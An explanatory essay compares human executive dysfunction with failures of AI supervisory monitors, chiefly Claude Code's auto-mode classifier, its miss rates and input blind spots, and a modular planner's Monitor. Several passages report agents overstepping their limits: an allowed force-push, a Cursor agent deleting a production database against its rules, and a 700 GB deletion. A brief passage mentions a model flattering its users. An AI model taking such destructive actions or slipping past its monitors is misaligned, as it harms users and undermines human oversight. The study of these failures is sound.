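# How supervisory modules in AI fail, compared with human executive dysfunction

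## The idea of a supervisor over a base system, in brains and in AI

A supervisory system monitors another system as it carries out a task and steps in when routine is not enough. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1970s to explain how people keep their behaviour directed at a goal. The abilities involved (planning, inhibition, switching, checking) are called executive function, and their breakdown, executive dysfunction, often follows damage to the frontal lobes. AI engineers now build similar systems, in which one model does the work and a second model checks it. These checks also fail, and some of the failures closely resemble those seen in neurological patients.

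In *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist*, D'Esposito (2023) retells a case from an older colleague, Frank Benson. A patient on a ward in Boston had diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance, and his doctors had to limit how much he drank. The staff told him not to drink any water or go near the fountain. Within a few minutes he was drinking from it. When someone asked what he had just been told, he immediately repeated the order correctly.

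The AI case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a second model checks the riskier commands before they run and can block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical miss. A user tells the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The second model correctly classifies the force-push as dangerous but allows it because it treats the user's vague request as permission.

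In both cases, the action went ahead even though the information that should have stopped it was present. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what a supervisor does at each step.

### Norman and Shallice's model of action

People do most things without deliberate attention. In the best-known account of how this works, *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed that the mind stores learned routines for action, which they called schemas. A schema is dormant until something activates it. It then has an activation value, which depends on the larger routine it belongs to, the person's motives, and how well the scene in front of them matches the schema's trigger conditions. Once the value passes a threshold, the schema takes control and the movement follows.

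When someone makes tea, the overall routine activates schemas for its parts, such as filling the kettle, fetching a cup and pouring the milk, and the sight of the kettle triggers the filling schema. Schemas that need the same hand conflict and lower each other's activation, so a small lead grows until one wins. Schemas that don't conflict can run at the same time. Norman and Shallice called this competition contention scheduling, and it needs no supervisor. Cooper and Shallice later built a working computer model of it in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*.

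The same person is now in a friend's kitchen. At home, the cups are in the cupboard above the kettle. The friend also has a cupboard above the kettle, but has just said that the cups are by the door. The home routine still activates. The supervisory attentional system monitors what is going on and intervenes only by adding activation to some schemas or taking it away from others. It does not pick the winning schema or issue the movement.

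Suppose the threshold is 6, and habit and the sight of the cupboard give "open the cupboard above the kettle" a value of 7, while "try the cupboard by the door" has only 4. Without the supervisor, the person opens the wrong cupboard. If the supervisor adds 4 to the second schema and takes 3 from the first, the second wins by 8 to 4. But these adjustments last only while the person is paying attention. If their mind wanders a moment too early, the values return to 7 and 4. One of the two psychologists described deciding against another bite of a very rich dessert, then eating the cake when his attention briefly lapsed.

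Because the supervisor can only bias the competition between schemas, it can work perfectly and still be overridden by a strong enough trigger. Norman and Shallice pointed to the Stroop effect, in which people have trouble naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Once a schema is selected, it keeps running, whatever happens to its activation value, until it reaches its goal or lacks something it needs. Stopping it sooner requires something to actively switch it off.

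The supervisor is also slow and has limited capacity, so it makes sense to save it for the occasions that need it. Norman and Shallice listed five:

- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting when something has gone wrong
- carrying out new or poorly learned sequences
- acting where the situation is dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or a temptation

The friend's kitchen involves at least the third and the fifth. When supervision lapses in such a situation, healthy people make what psychologists call capture errors, in which a cue or a more familiar routine takes over from the intended one. One man went to his garage to drive to work but stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket.

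Norman and Shallice's model predicts that if brain damage removes the supervisor and leaves only contention scheduling, a person will get stuck on one schema when it is far stronger than its rivals, and keep switching between schemas when several are about equally strong. One fault would therefore produce both rigidity and distractibility, which look like opposite problems, and Norman and Shallice noted that frontal patients show both. Later researchers extended the account to utilization behaviour, in which patients use whatever objects they see, though others doubt that the brain contains a separate supervisor.

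Frontal damage has many causes, including strokes, burst aneurysms, head injuries, infections and some forms of dementia. Its effects vary because different parts of the frontal lobes do different jobs. D'Esposito counts at least twelve functionally distinct areas in the outer part of the prefrontal cortex alone. In *Utilization Behavior*, Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) found a similar range of causes and lesion sites for that one symptom.

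### Monitoring goes up, control goes down

Norman and Shallice gave their supervisor two jobs, watching and biasing, but wrote much more about biasing. In memory research, Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990) separates the two cleanly. They wanted to explain how students judge what they have learned and decide what to study next. They split thinking into an object-level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level but is not itself modeled by it.

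Information passes between the levels in both directions. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the lower level and updates its picture of the situation. Through control, it changes the lower level by starting, continuing or ending an action. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The two are logically independent, because control gives the meta-level no information about the lower level and monitoring does not change the lower level. A system can therefore have either one without the other.

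A student is monitoring their learning when they feel sure of a word, and controlling it when they decide to move on to the next. If they then can't recall the word in the exam, either step might have gone wrong.

### The same parts in an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual components, which are planning, memory, tools and some control flow that determines what happens next. The model proposes an action, such as running a command. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The full run is called a trajectory. At each step the model works from its context, which is the text it has been given so far, including the user's request, any standing instructions and whatever earlier steps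 have added.

The base agent is the model that proposes and carries out actions. A monitor is a model or process that checks those actions, or the reasoning behind them, and outputs a judgement. A controller changes what the base agent does, for instance by blocking or redirecting it. The monitor and controller together make up the supervisor. Upreti and colleagues place the supervisor above the loop and say that current agent frameworks usually lack one.

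Auto mode has all of these parts. Claude is the base agent. It can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check, but most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the monitor. In the original version, the monitor was a second Claude model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to err on the side of blocking, and reasons at more length only about the actions flagged in that first pass. If the verdict is still "block", the controller stops the action and tells the base agent to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the controller passes the decision to a human, or ends the process if no human is available.

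Anthropic tried the full check on a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it let 17% through. The quick pass alone had missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, against 0.4% for the full check, so the extra reasoning made the monitor more convenient but somewhat less safe. In a larger test, the monitor did better than human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Auto mode stopped 89% of these commands, far more than the 13.6% the testers stopped, although the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than a real owner would.

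A rule in the context is easily confused with a monitor, but they are different things. In April 2026 a different coding agent, Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the company's cloud provider wiped out the database and the backups. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) recounts that the agent had standing instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But those instructions were text for the base agent to follow, and such text cannot block a command.

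Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey work on whether language models can monitor and regulate their own processing, and find no agreed definition of "metacognition". Researchers often use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its answer. This usage combines noticing a mistake with fixing it, two processes that Nelson and Narens wanted to distinguish.

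### Four places where supervision can break

Supervision can fail at four points as information travels up to the monitor and back down: in what reaches the monitor, what the monitor computes, whether its judgement changes the action, and what the system reports.

**The monitor's input.** A student who has just read a word still has it in short-term memory, and may mistake that for having learned it. Nelson and Narens mention early results in which people predicted their later recall better if they waited a little before judging. In auto mode, the monitor's input is incomplete by design. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results that tools return, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, when an agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor has no way to check whether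 the agent looked the name up or made it up. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the monitor more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, which reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

**What the monitor computes.** A monitor can have good input and still judge it badly. In an earlier experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get everything right. They then recalled 49% of the items. They probably misjudged their own learning, though some may have got bored and stopped. The monitor in the force-push case also made a bad judgement from good input. It had the user's words and the command, and it correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.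 It returned "allow", and the controller let the command run, as it should after that verdict.

**Whether the judgement changes the action.** The man at the water fountain is harder to place, because failures that look the same from outside may well have different causes. He had clearly taken in the order, since he could repeat it, but it is unclear from the story whether he noticed he was breaking it as he bent down to drink. If he did, his supervision failed between judgement and action. If he didn't, it failed a step earlier, closer to where auto mode's did.

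Nelson and Narens described a purely "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no power over it. Upreti and colleagues see the same condition in current language models. In their account, the models' stated confidence rises and falls with their accuracy, but the models often fail to use it when choosing what to do. A system's monitoring-control gap is the difference between how often it notices a problem and how often it acts properly on it.

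A controller's intervention can also make matters worse. In August 2026 a developer asked a Claude model for a script to clean up temporary files. Anthropic's safeguards flagged the script as risky and switched the session to older models, one of which ran the safety test and deleted 700 GB of the developer's data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* says only that the switch may have contributed to the loss, so the case only illustrates how such a failure could happen.

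People's accounts of their own thinking can leave out things that were there and add things that weren't. Nelson and Narens therefore treated such accounts the way an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need study. The patient correctly reported that he knew the rule, but this did not explain why he drank. The PocketOS agent also wrote a confession after the deletion, and Live Science took its headline from it. The agent correctly admitted that it had broken its rules, but the model generated the confession from the text then in its context, and an accurate admission produced that way need not contain the reason for the deletion.

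## When a machine failure counts as the counterpart of a human one

A language model can score the same as a patient on a neurological test for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short 30-point test that doctors use to screen for early dementia. Doctors generally treat a score of 26 or more as normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. Dayan and colleagues reported that almost all the models showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse.

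ChatGPT 4 and Claude scored below the cutoff because each lost two points for failing to name the place and city they were in. With those points, both would have scored 27. When asked where it was, Claude replied that the answer depended on where the user was. Dayan and colleagues noted that patients with dementia often turn the question back on the doctor in the same way.

The tests of executive function have a similar problem. In the trail-making task, a person draws a line that alternates between circled numbers and letters, and someone who has trouble switching between the two sequences gets it wrong. All five models scored zero, but Claude described the correct route in words and failed only to draw it, so its zero is poor evidence of trouble with switching. On an additional Stroop test, four of the five failed when the word and the ink colour disagreed. A person who can't suppress the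 habit of reading says the printed word, but some of the models' answers matched neither the word nor the ink, which suggests that those models had trouble reading the image.

None of the models in the BMJ study had declined. An "older" chatbot in the study was one released earlier, and it was worse from the start, as a commenter on Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) pointed out. The paper appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which traditionally carries light-hearted research, and it states that the clinical terms were used "solely as a metaphor". BMJ Group still headlined its press release *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, and ScienceAlert described even ChatGPT 4o's normal score as mild impairment. A later preprint, *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models*, covered newer models, including GPT-5 and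 Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did well on language and often badly on visual tasks, and clock drawing and trail making were again the hardest.

### Comparing a machine with its own copy

Psychiatry and neuropsychology have standards for deciding when a resemblance is meaningful. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) turned these into three criteria for machines, which they call cause, alternatives and correspondence. The criteria are meant to determine when an experiment on an AI system can provide evidence about a particular human process, such as the one behind depression.

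The cause criterion requires evidence that something in the machine's history changed it. Doctors compare patients with the general population or with how they functioned before. Researchers can make a more controlled comparison with a trained model because they can copy it exactly. They expose one copy to the suspected cause, leave the other alone, and run both many times. Any reliable difference between the copies then comes from that cause. The dementia study had no such comparison because it tested the chatbots only in their existing state.

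A study should also establish whether the machine lost an ability or only changed what it tends to do. A monitor that can no longer recognise a dangerous command has a different fault from one that recognises it and lets it through, and a questionnaire score can't distinguish them. The study should check whether the change persists in a new conversation, because a change that persists is in the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets), while one that disappears was in the context.

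### Ruling out other explanations

Neuropsychologists check whether a low memory score reflects poor memory, because the patient may have been distracted, unwilling or faking. One check is a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them.

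When a language model answers like a patient, the most serious alternative explanation is that it is extrapolating from its training text, which includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and people's accounts of their own illnesses. Animal experiments don't have this problem, because animals can't read descriptions of the symptoms they show.

Schulz and Scheuber tried a test for whether a machine failure counts as the counterpart of a human one on a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues. In that experiment, GPT-4 first scored in the range for little or no anxiety on a 20-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. After it was given a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, its score rose into the high range. The score fell partway after a relaxation text, and Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the drop to the relaxation exercise.

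Schulz and Scheuber showed the same texts to models from other developers and asked what a person who had read them would score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score in each condition. All three said they did not know the study. The original result could therefore come from an anxious state or from the model continuing the text, since both would produce the same answers. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast. They treat this as a reason to examine that model's internals, but not as evidence that it was anxious.

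A forecast requires a text to show the forecaster. If training has changed the weights, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy", which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the experience was enough to produce the effect.

An older experiment on people shows why it matters whether someone goes through something or is only told about it. Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face by shocking them after it appeared, letting them watch someone else get shocked, or telling them that a shock would come. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock did not react.

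Researchers also have to rule out other explanations. The model may be playing a character it learned from text, as when a researcher asks it to act like a patient on a card-sorting test. The test may measure something different in a machine, as with Claude's score of zero on the trail-making test. If a second model grades the answers, it may be biased, which researchers can check with human graders. Or an intervention may have damaged the machine generally, in which case it will do worse on unrelated tasks too.

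### What learned helplessness turned out to be

A change that passes these checks may still match the wrong theory of the human disorder, because rival theories often predict the same behaviour. Psychologists faced this problem for decades in research on learned helplessness, an animal model of depression.

In the 1960s, Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first and received the same shocks, but nothing it did had any effect. Later, in a different box, the dogs could escape a shock by jumping over a small hurdle. The dogs that had been able to press a panel learned this well, as did dogs that had never had a shock. The dogs without control failed to learn it. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference.

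*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes a possibility that Seligman and Maier had not originally considered. Prolonged shock might make any animal passive, and the dogs with a panel might have been protected by learning that they had control. Both theories predict what the dogs did, but their predictions about the brain differ. If animals with control stay active only because they never learned to be helpless, their brains have no passivity to suppress. If learning that they have control protects them, some part of the brain must suppress the passivity, and switching that part off should leave them passive even when they have control.

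*Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) summarises an experiment the group had run in rats a year earlier to test this. The rats received shocks in pairs, and one rat in each pair could end the shock for both by turning a wheel. Beforehand, the researchers injected some rats with muscimol, which temporarily silenced part of the prefrontal cortex. The injected rats that could end the shock still learned to turn the wheel at the normal rate, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Silencing the same area made no difference to the rats without control.

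The group then did the reverse experiment. Baratta and colleagues report that rats later escaped well if the researchers had activated the area during inescapable shocks. Maier and Seligman reversed their theory and now propose that the prefrontal cortex detects that an action ends the shock, then inhibits a brainstem nucleus whose activity produces the passivity. This is roughly what Nelson and Narens mean by monitoring and control of a lower system.

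Nearly all of this work used male rats. Females learned to turn the wheel just as well, but control did not protect them. They relied on the brain's habit system, while the males used a goal-directed system that includes the prefrontal cortex. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females shifted to the goal-directed system and control began to protect them. Two rats can therefore perform the same action equally well through different circuits, with control protecting only one of them.

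To meet the correspondence criterion, researchers need an experiment like the silencing one. They have to name a theory and its rivals, find an intervention for which the theories predict different results, and get the result that the named theory predicts. A match doesn't count in the theory's favour if other models could have forecast the result from text. A machine has no serotonin or brainstem, so Schulz and Scheuber compare the steps that turn inputs into behaviour. The cause has to carry the same information in both cases. For example, a rat with no wheel and an agent whose tools fail whatever it does both get the information that their actions don't change the outcome.

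### The audit

Schulz and Scheuber applied the three criteria to 43 published studies, in which researchers described a machine in psychiatric language or tried to produce something like a psychiatric state in it.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The second row adds up to 42 because no alternative explanation applied to one of the studies. Most researchers had compared the machine with an identical copy, but usually recorded only an output, such as a questionnaire score. Nobody studying a machine trained on text had run a forecast or a told copy. In 12 of the 13 contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

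Only three studies tested a named theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. In one, Schulz repeated the paired design with a small language model. In each pair, two identical copies carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. The copies with control later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. Schulz did not run a told copy in this study either, so extrapolation could still explain the result.

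The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because two language models rated the studies and no human coder has checked the ratings. The two sets of ratings matched on the overall class of 41 studies but less often on the alternatives criterion. Many of the safety studies never claimed to have found a human process, so rating them "not tested" is not a criticism.

### From patients to supervisors

Schulz and Scheuber ask whether psychiatrists can learn something about people from a machine. A comparison between executive dysfunction and AI supervisors instead takes what neuropsychologists have learned from long study of patients and applies it to a machine. The comparison is worth making only if it lets an engineer who knows the human disorder predict where a supervisor will break and which repair will work, before anyone has seen the failure or tried the repair.

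The cause criterion is easier to meet in this direction because engineers can run the same base agent with and without its monitor and compare the results. This test, called an ablation, is the machine equivalent of a lesion, though much more precise than a stroke. But some of the resemblance comes from the design, and a prediction is informative only if an engineer could not have derived it from that design. Anthropic built auto mode with separate parts for judging and blocking, so engineers would already expect that either part can fail without the other, and that more dangerous commands run when the monitor is off.

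The extrapolation objection, that the agent may only have been imitating something in its training text, also changes. If the agent deleted a database, the database is gone either way. The explanation still matters for the repair, because removing a misleading story from the context won't fix a fault in the weights.

Correspondence remains the hardest criterion. Suppose an agent, like the man at the water fountain, breaks a rule it can still repeat. In Norman and Shallice's terms, a cue in front of the agent may have activated the wrong action too strongly for the rule to hold it back. Alternatively, the rule may be so far back in a long context that it has little influence until someone asks about it. In both cases, the agent would break the rule and still state it correctly afterwards. Removing only the cue should improve the agent's behaviour on Norman and Shallice's account but not on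 the other. Moving the rule closer to the end of the context should help most if distance was the problem. If removing the cue works, the engineer has learned something from neuropsychology. A machine failure is the counterpart of a human one only when it has the same cause and responds the same way to an intervention like this.

### Clinical names for machine faults

People who use clinical terms for AI often have a practical reason. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) starts from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users. Some people called this sycophancy, others an alignment failure or reward hacking, and nobody had a standard way to compare it with milder cases in other models. Standard case reports helped doctors solve a similar problem with scattered observations, and doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of such reports.

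M-CARE combines a 13-section case report for AI systems with a classification by cause. Two models may both state falsehoods, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when it is unsure. A label based on the symptom would be the same for both, although retraining would help the first model and rewriting the instructions would help the second.

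Jeong sorts 20 cases into five categories, which include faults from training a model to please people, instructions that override its normal behaviour, and problems of context and memory. Only one case is a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. In the experiment, strong instructions overrode the model's default behaviour to very different degrees across five games, from 0.75 on Jeong's index in a trust game to 0.10 in chess.

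Classifying faults by cause is useful, and Jeong's division between weights and instructions is close to Schulz and Scheuber's test of whether a change survives a new conversation. But the treatments depend only on that division. An engineer who finds that an instruction causes a fault will rewrite the instruction, whatever the condition is called. Jeong mainly borrows medicine's way of keeping records, which can be used even if the machine's fault doesn't work like any human disorder.

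Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*. They start from a theory that a mental disorder is a set of symptoms that sustain each other. For example, guilt may lower a person's mood, which brings on hopelessness and then more guilt. They looked in twelve language models for internal features that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania, and strengthened them one at a time. Each model answered 30 questions about its symptoms over 50 rounds. When answering each question, it saw only its previous answers to the other 29.

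Turning up one depressive feature raised the other depressive features more than the manic ones. Many stayed high after round 25, when the researchers stopped intervening. In a separate test, telling the models to answer normally worked less well when several features were active at once than when only one was.

The questions were the same with and without the intervention, so they can't explain why the answers diverged at first. The persistence is less convincing, because the model's input in round 26 included answers from the round before, when the feature was still turned up, and gloomy answers could be enough to produce more gloomy answers. Lee and colleagues also set aside the persona explanation because personas are hard to define in a testable way, but Schulz and Scheuber offer a test, which is to find the internal feature that represents the persona, remove it, and see whether the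 change remains.

Lee and colleagues have a better reply to the suggestion that the models were just staying consistent. If the models were doing that, a single symptom should have been harder to correct than a mixture, but the researchers found the opposite, except in most of the smallest models. They concede that they did not cleanly rule out every alternative. They also studied symptoms of content, such as guilt and grandiosity, and left out faults of process, such as impaired attention, which would be more relevant to a supervisor.

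In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) lists "neuroses" in agents that navigate a grid, and gives each one a detector and a fix. In a perseveration loop, the agent moves back and forth between two squares without making progress. This can happen when the agent always moves to the neighbouring square it fears least. For example, if square A has a fear value of 0.1 and its neighbours have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the agent moves from A to the 0.3 square, B. If B's other two neighbours are both at 0.4, the agent then returns to A and repeats the cycle.

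The agent gets stuck because its rule does not account for its last move. One of Howard's fixes is a penalty for undoing that move. With a penalty of 0.4, A counts as 0.5 when the agent is on B, so the agent moves to one of the 0.4 squares instead.

The loop follows from the numbers and the rule, so extrapolation from text is not an issue here. Howard compares it to a socially anxious person who alternates between staying at home and going for solitary walks to avoid a party. The pattern is similar, but that person remembers yesterday's walk, and Howard offers no evidence that a penalty for going back would get them to the party. The fix came from working through the agent's rule, which an engineer could have done without knowing about anxiety.

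## What a monitor computes, and what happens when it is removed

Norman and Shallice listed the occasions that call for supervision but did not explain how the supervisory system detects them. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, found the same gap in most theories of control. They argued that without an account of detection, control remains a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that part of the brain measures conflict, meaning competition between incompatible responses, and that other parts strengthen their control when conflict rises.

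Ordinary experiments had already suggested that people adjust their control as they go. After an error, people slow down and become more accurate. In the Stroop task, the printed word interferes most on the first one or two trials of a block, and it interferes less when mismatched words are common. A conflict monitor would explain all of this. The first mismatched word would produce a lot of conflict, control would increase, and the next mismatched word would interfere less.

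### A measure of competition

In Botvinick and colleagues' computer models, each possible response has an activation, and incompatible responses inhibit each other through connections with negative weights. Conflict is the negative sum, over all pairs of competing responses, of the product of their activations (a) and the weight of the connection between them (w):

conflict = −Σ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Suppose the word "red" appears in green ink, the weight is −1, and each pair counts once. If the response "green" has an activation of 0.9 and "red" has 0.1, conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both have an activation of 0.5, conflict is 0.25. Adding a third response, "blue", at 0.1 would then create two more pairs that contribute 0.05 each, bringing the total to 0.35. Conflict is zero when only one response is active and highest when several incompatible responses are all strongly active.

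Swapping the first two activations, so that "red" has 0.9 and "green" has 0.1, also gives 0.09, even though the person is now about to make a mistake. The formula does not depend on which response is correct.

The theory can still explain how the brain reacts to errors. Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage called the error-related negativity. In Botvinick and colleagues' explanation, the person responds before they have finished processing what they saw. Processing continues after the response, so the correct response gains activation while the wrong one is still fading. If both activations are 0.6 at some moment just after the mistake, conflict reaches 0.36. After a correct response, further processing only strengthens the response already made, so conflict does not peak in this way.

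This kind of monitor can therefore detect many errors without being told the right answer. But it would miss an error if the person never works out the right answer, because the correct response would never become active.

Botvinick and colleagues placed the monitor in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe. Brain scans show more activity there when people override a habit, choose between equally acceptable responses, or make errors. In one experiment Botvinick and colleagues review, people saw the letters B, J, Q and Y and either read each one aloud or replied with a different letter according to a rule, such as "Y" for J. The region was more active when they had to follow the rule.

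Other scans separated the monitor from the controller. *Dissociating the Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (MacDonald, Cohen and colleagues) found that an outer area of the left frontal lobe was more active while people prepared to name an ink colour, and the anterior cingulate was more active when a mismatched word appeared. *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control* (Kerns, Cohen and colleagues) found that cingulate activity during conflict predicted greater prefrontal activity and a change in behaviour afterwards, as the theory requires.

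### Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate

Brain damage provides a stronger test than scans of whether control depends on a region, because scans can't show whether an active region is needed. In 2005 Fellows and Farah tested patients with anterior cingulate damage on the Stroop task and on a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one signal and hold back at another. According to *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, the patients adjusted normally when the amount of conflict changed. One had extensive damage in both hemispheres, so an intact region on the other side is unlikely to explain the result. In other studies, patients with cingulate damage still slowed down after errors, as healthy people do.

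In some cases, an intact anterior cingulate on one side may have helped patients keep control. Naccache et al. (2005) studied a patient, RMB, who kept control on Stroop tasks but no longer felt the mental effort that usually goes with it. RMB's right anterior cingulate was undamaged, and its electrical activity rose and fell with performance.

Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues report the largest test in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (2024). They gave the Stroop task to patients with strokes or tumours, 176 of whom had damage mainly in either the frontal lobes or the back of the brain. Each patient had two minutes to name the ink colours of 112 mismatched colour words. Poor scores were associated with damage to the left outer frontal lobe, and adding information about the anterior cingulate did not improve the statistical model. In the same group, damage to the inner frontal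 surface did affect how many words beginning with S a patient could list, so the study had enough patients with damage there to detect an effect.

There are two reasons for caution. All the patients had damage on one side only, so the other side could have compensated. Every word on the sheet was also mismatched, so patients could have raised their control at the start and left it there, giving a monitor little to adjust. Cipolotti and colleagues reply that damage should worsen the total score whether the region exerts control or only adjusts it. They also cite contrary results, including a study of 15 patients whose surgeons had deliberately destroyed part of the region on both sides, in which those with larger lesions did worse on the Stroop task.

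Damage to the region does have some effects. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction*, tested five patients with damage in and around it. The patients could report their errors and slowed down after them, but had trouble predicting them rapidly. Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026), in *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, used electrodes to record how differently the brains of 68 stroke patients responded to good and bad news about each guess in a guessing game. The difference averaged 0.81 microvolts in most patients but only 0.05 in the six with damage to the rear part of the right anterior cingulate.

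That result comes from six people, and the signal concerns whether an action achieved its goal, not competition between responses. Researchers still disagree about what the region does. Clairis and Lopez-Persem, in *Debates on the dorsomedial prefrontal/dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, count more than fifteen mental processes that others have linked to it and its surroundings.

Cipolotti and colleagues also object to a conflict monitor on logical grounds. If someone typing "kilo" hits "l" instead of the final "o", the error is just as bad as hitting "t", even though "l" is closer to the right key. How wrong a response is depends on the goal, and a useful conflict signal would therefore have to reflect the goal and all the actions that might serve it. But working that out is what the controller is for, so the controller would have to generate the signal it is supposed to use.

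This objection is strongest against a monitor that is meant to identify the right response. Botvinick and colleagues' monitor only indicates that responses are competing. The controller already represents the task, such as naming the ink colour, and uses the signal to set how strongly to favour that task. But such a monitor gives no warning when a single wrong response is strongly active and nothing competes with it.

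### An AI planner with a separate monitor

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes an AI system, the Modular Agentic Planner, whose monitor checks whether a response is right. The system has six modules, each a copy of the same language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) with its own instructions and usually two or three worked examples. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

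Mondal and colleagues replaced the puzzle's pegs with lists A, B and C, and its disks with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, to make GPT-4 less likely to recognise the puzzle from its training text. A player may move only the rightmost number in a list, and only to the end of a list whose numbers are all smaller than it. Suppose all three numbers start in list A in ascending order and must end up in list C in the same order.

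The TaskDecomposer first sets a subgoal, here to leave 0 in A and get 1 and 2 into B. The Actor then proposes two possible next moves. If it proposes moving 1 to B, the Monitor checks the move against each rule in turn and rejects it because 2 is to the right of 1. The Monitor sends its explanation back to the Actor, which tries again. This continues until the Actor has proposed two different legal moves. The only two in this position are moving 2 to B and moving 2 to C.

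The Predictor predicts what the lists would look like after each move, and the Evaluator estimates how many more moves the subgoal would need. The estimate is two if 2 is in C, since 1 can go to B and 2 can follow it, and three if 2 is in B, because 2 has to move out of B first. The system searches two moves ahead this way and takes the first move of the best path. An Orchestrator checks whether the lists match the subgoal and, once they do, moves the system on to the final goal.

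In the terms used for other agents, the Actor is the base agent. The controller is the ordinary program code that sends a rejected move back to the Actor. If the Monitor has not approved a move after ten exchanges, the controller uses the Actor's last proposal. The process takes a lot of computation. Mondal and colleagues measured an average of about 43 calls to the model for each three-disk problem.

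### Removing the Monitor

Mondal and colleagues tested the system on 24 three-disk problems, then removed one component at a time. They also tested GPT-4 without the other modules.

| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without the search ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-4 alone, no examples | 11% | 30% |
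| GPT-4 alone, two examples | 46% | 12% |

Illegal moves appeared only when the Monitor was missing. Mondal and colleagues concluded that the Monitor was the most important component, but the figures for illegal moves support a narrower claim, that no other module does its job. The figures for solved problems are less decisive, because the gap between removing the Monitor and removing the search is five percentage points, or about one problem in 24. The scoring also counts a problem as solved only if the plan contains no illegal moves, so removing the Monitor, which blocks them, was bound to lower the score.

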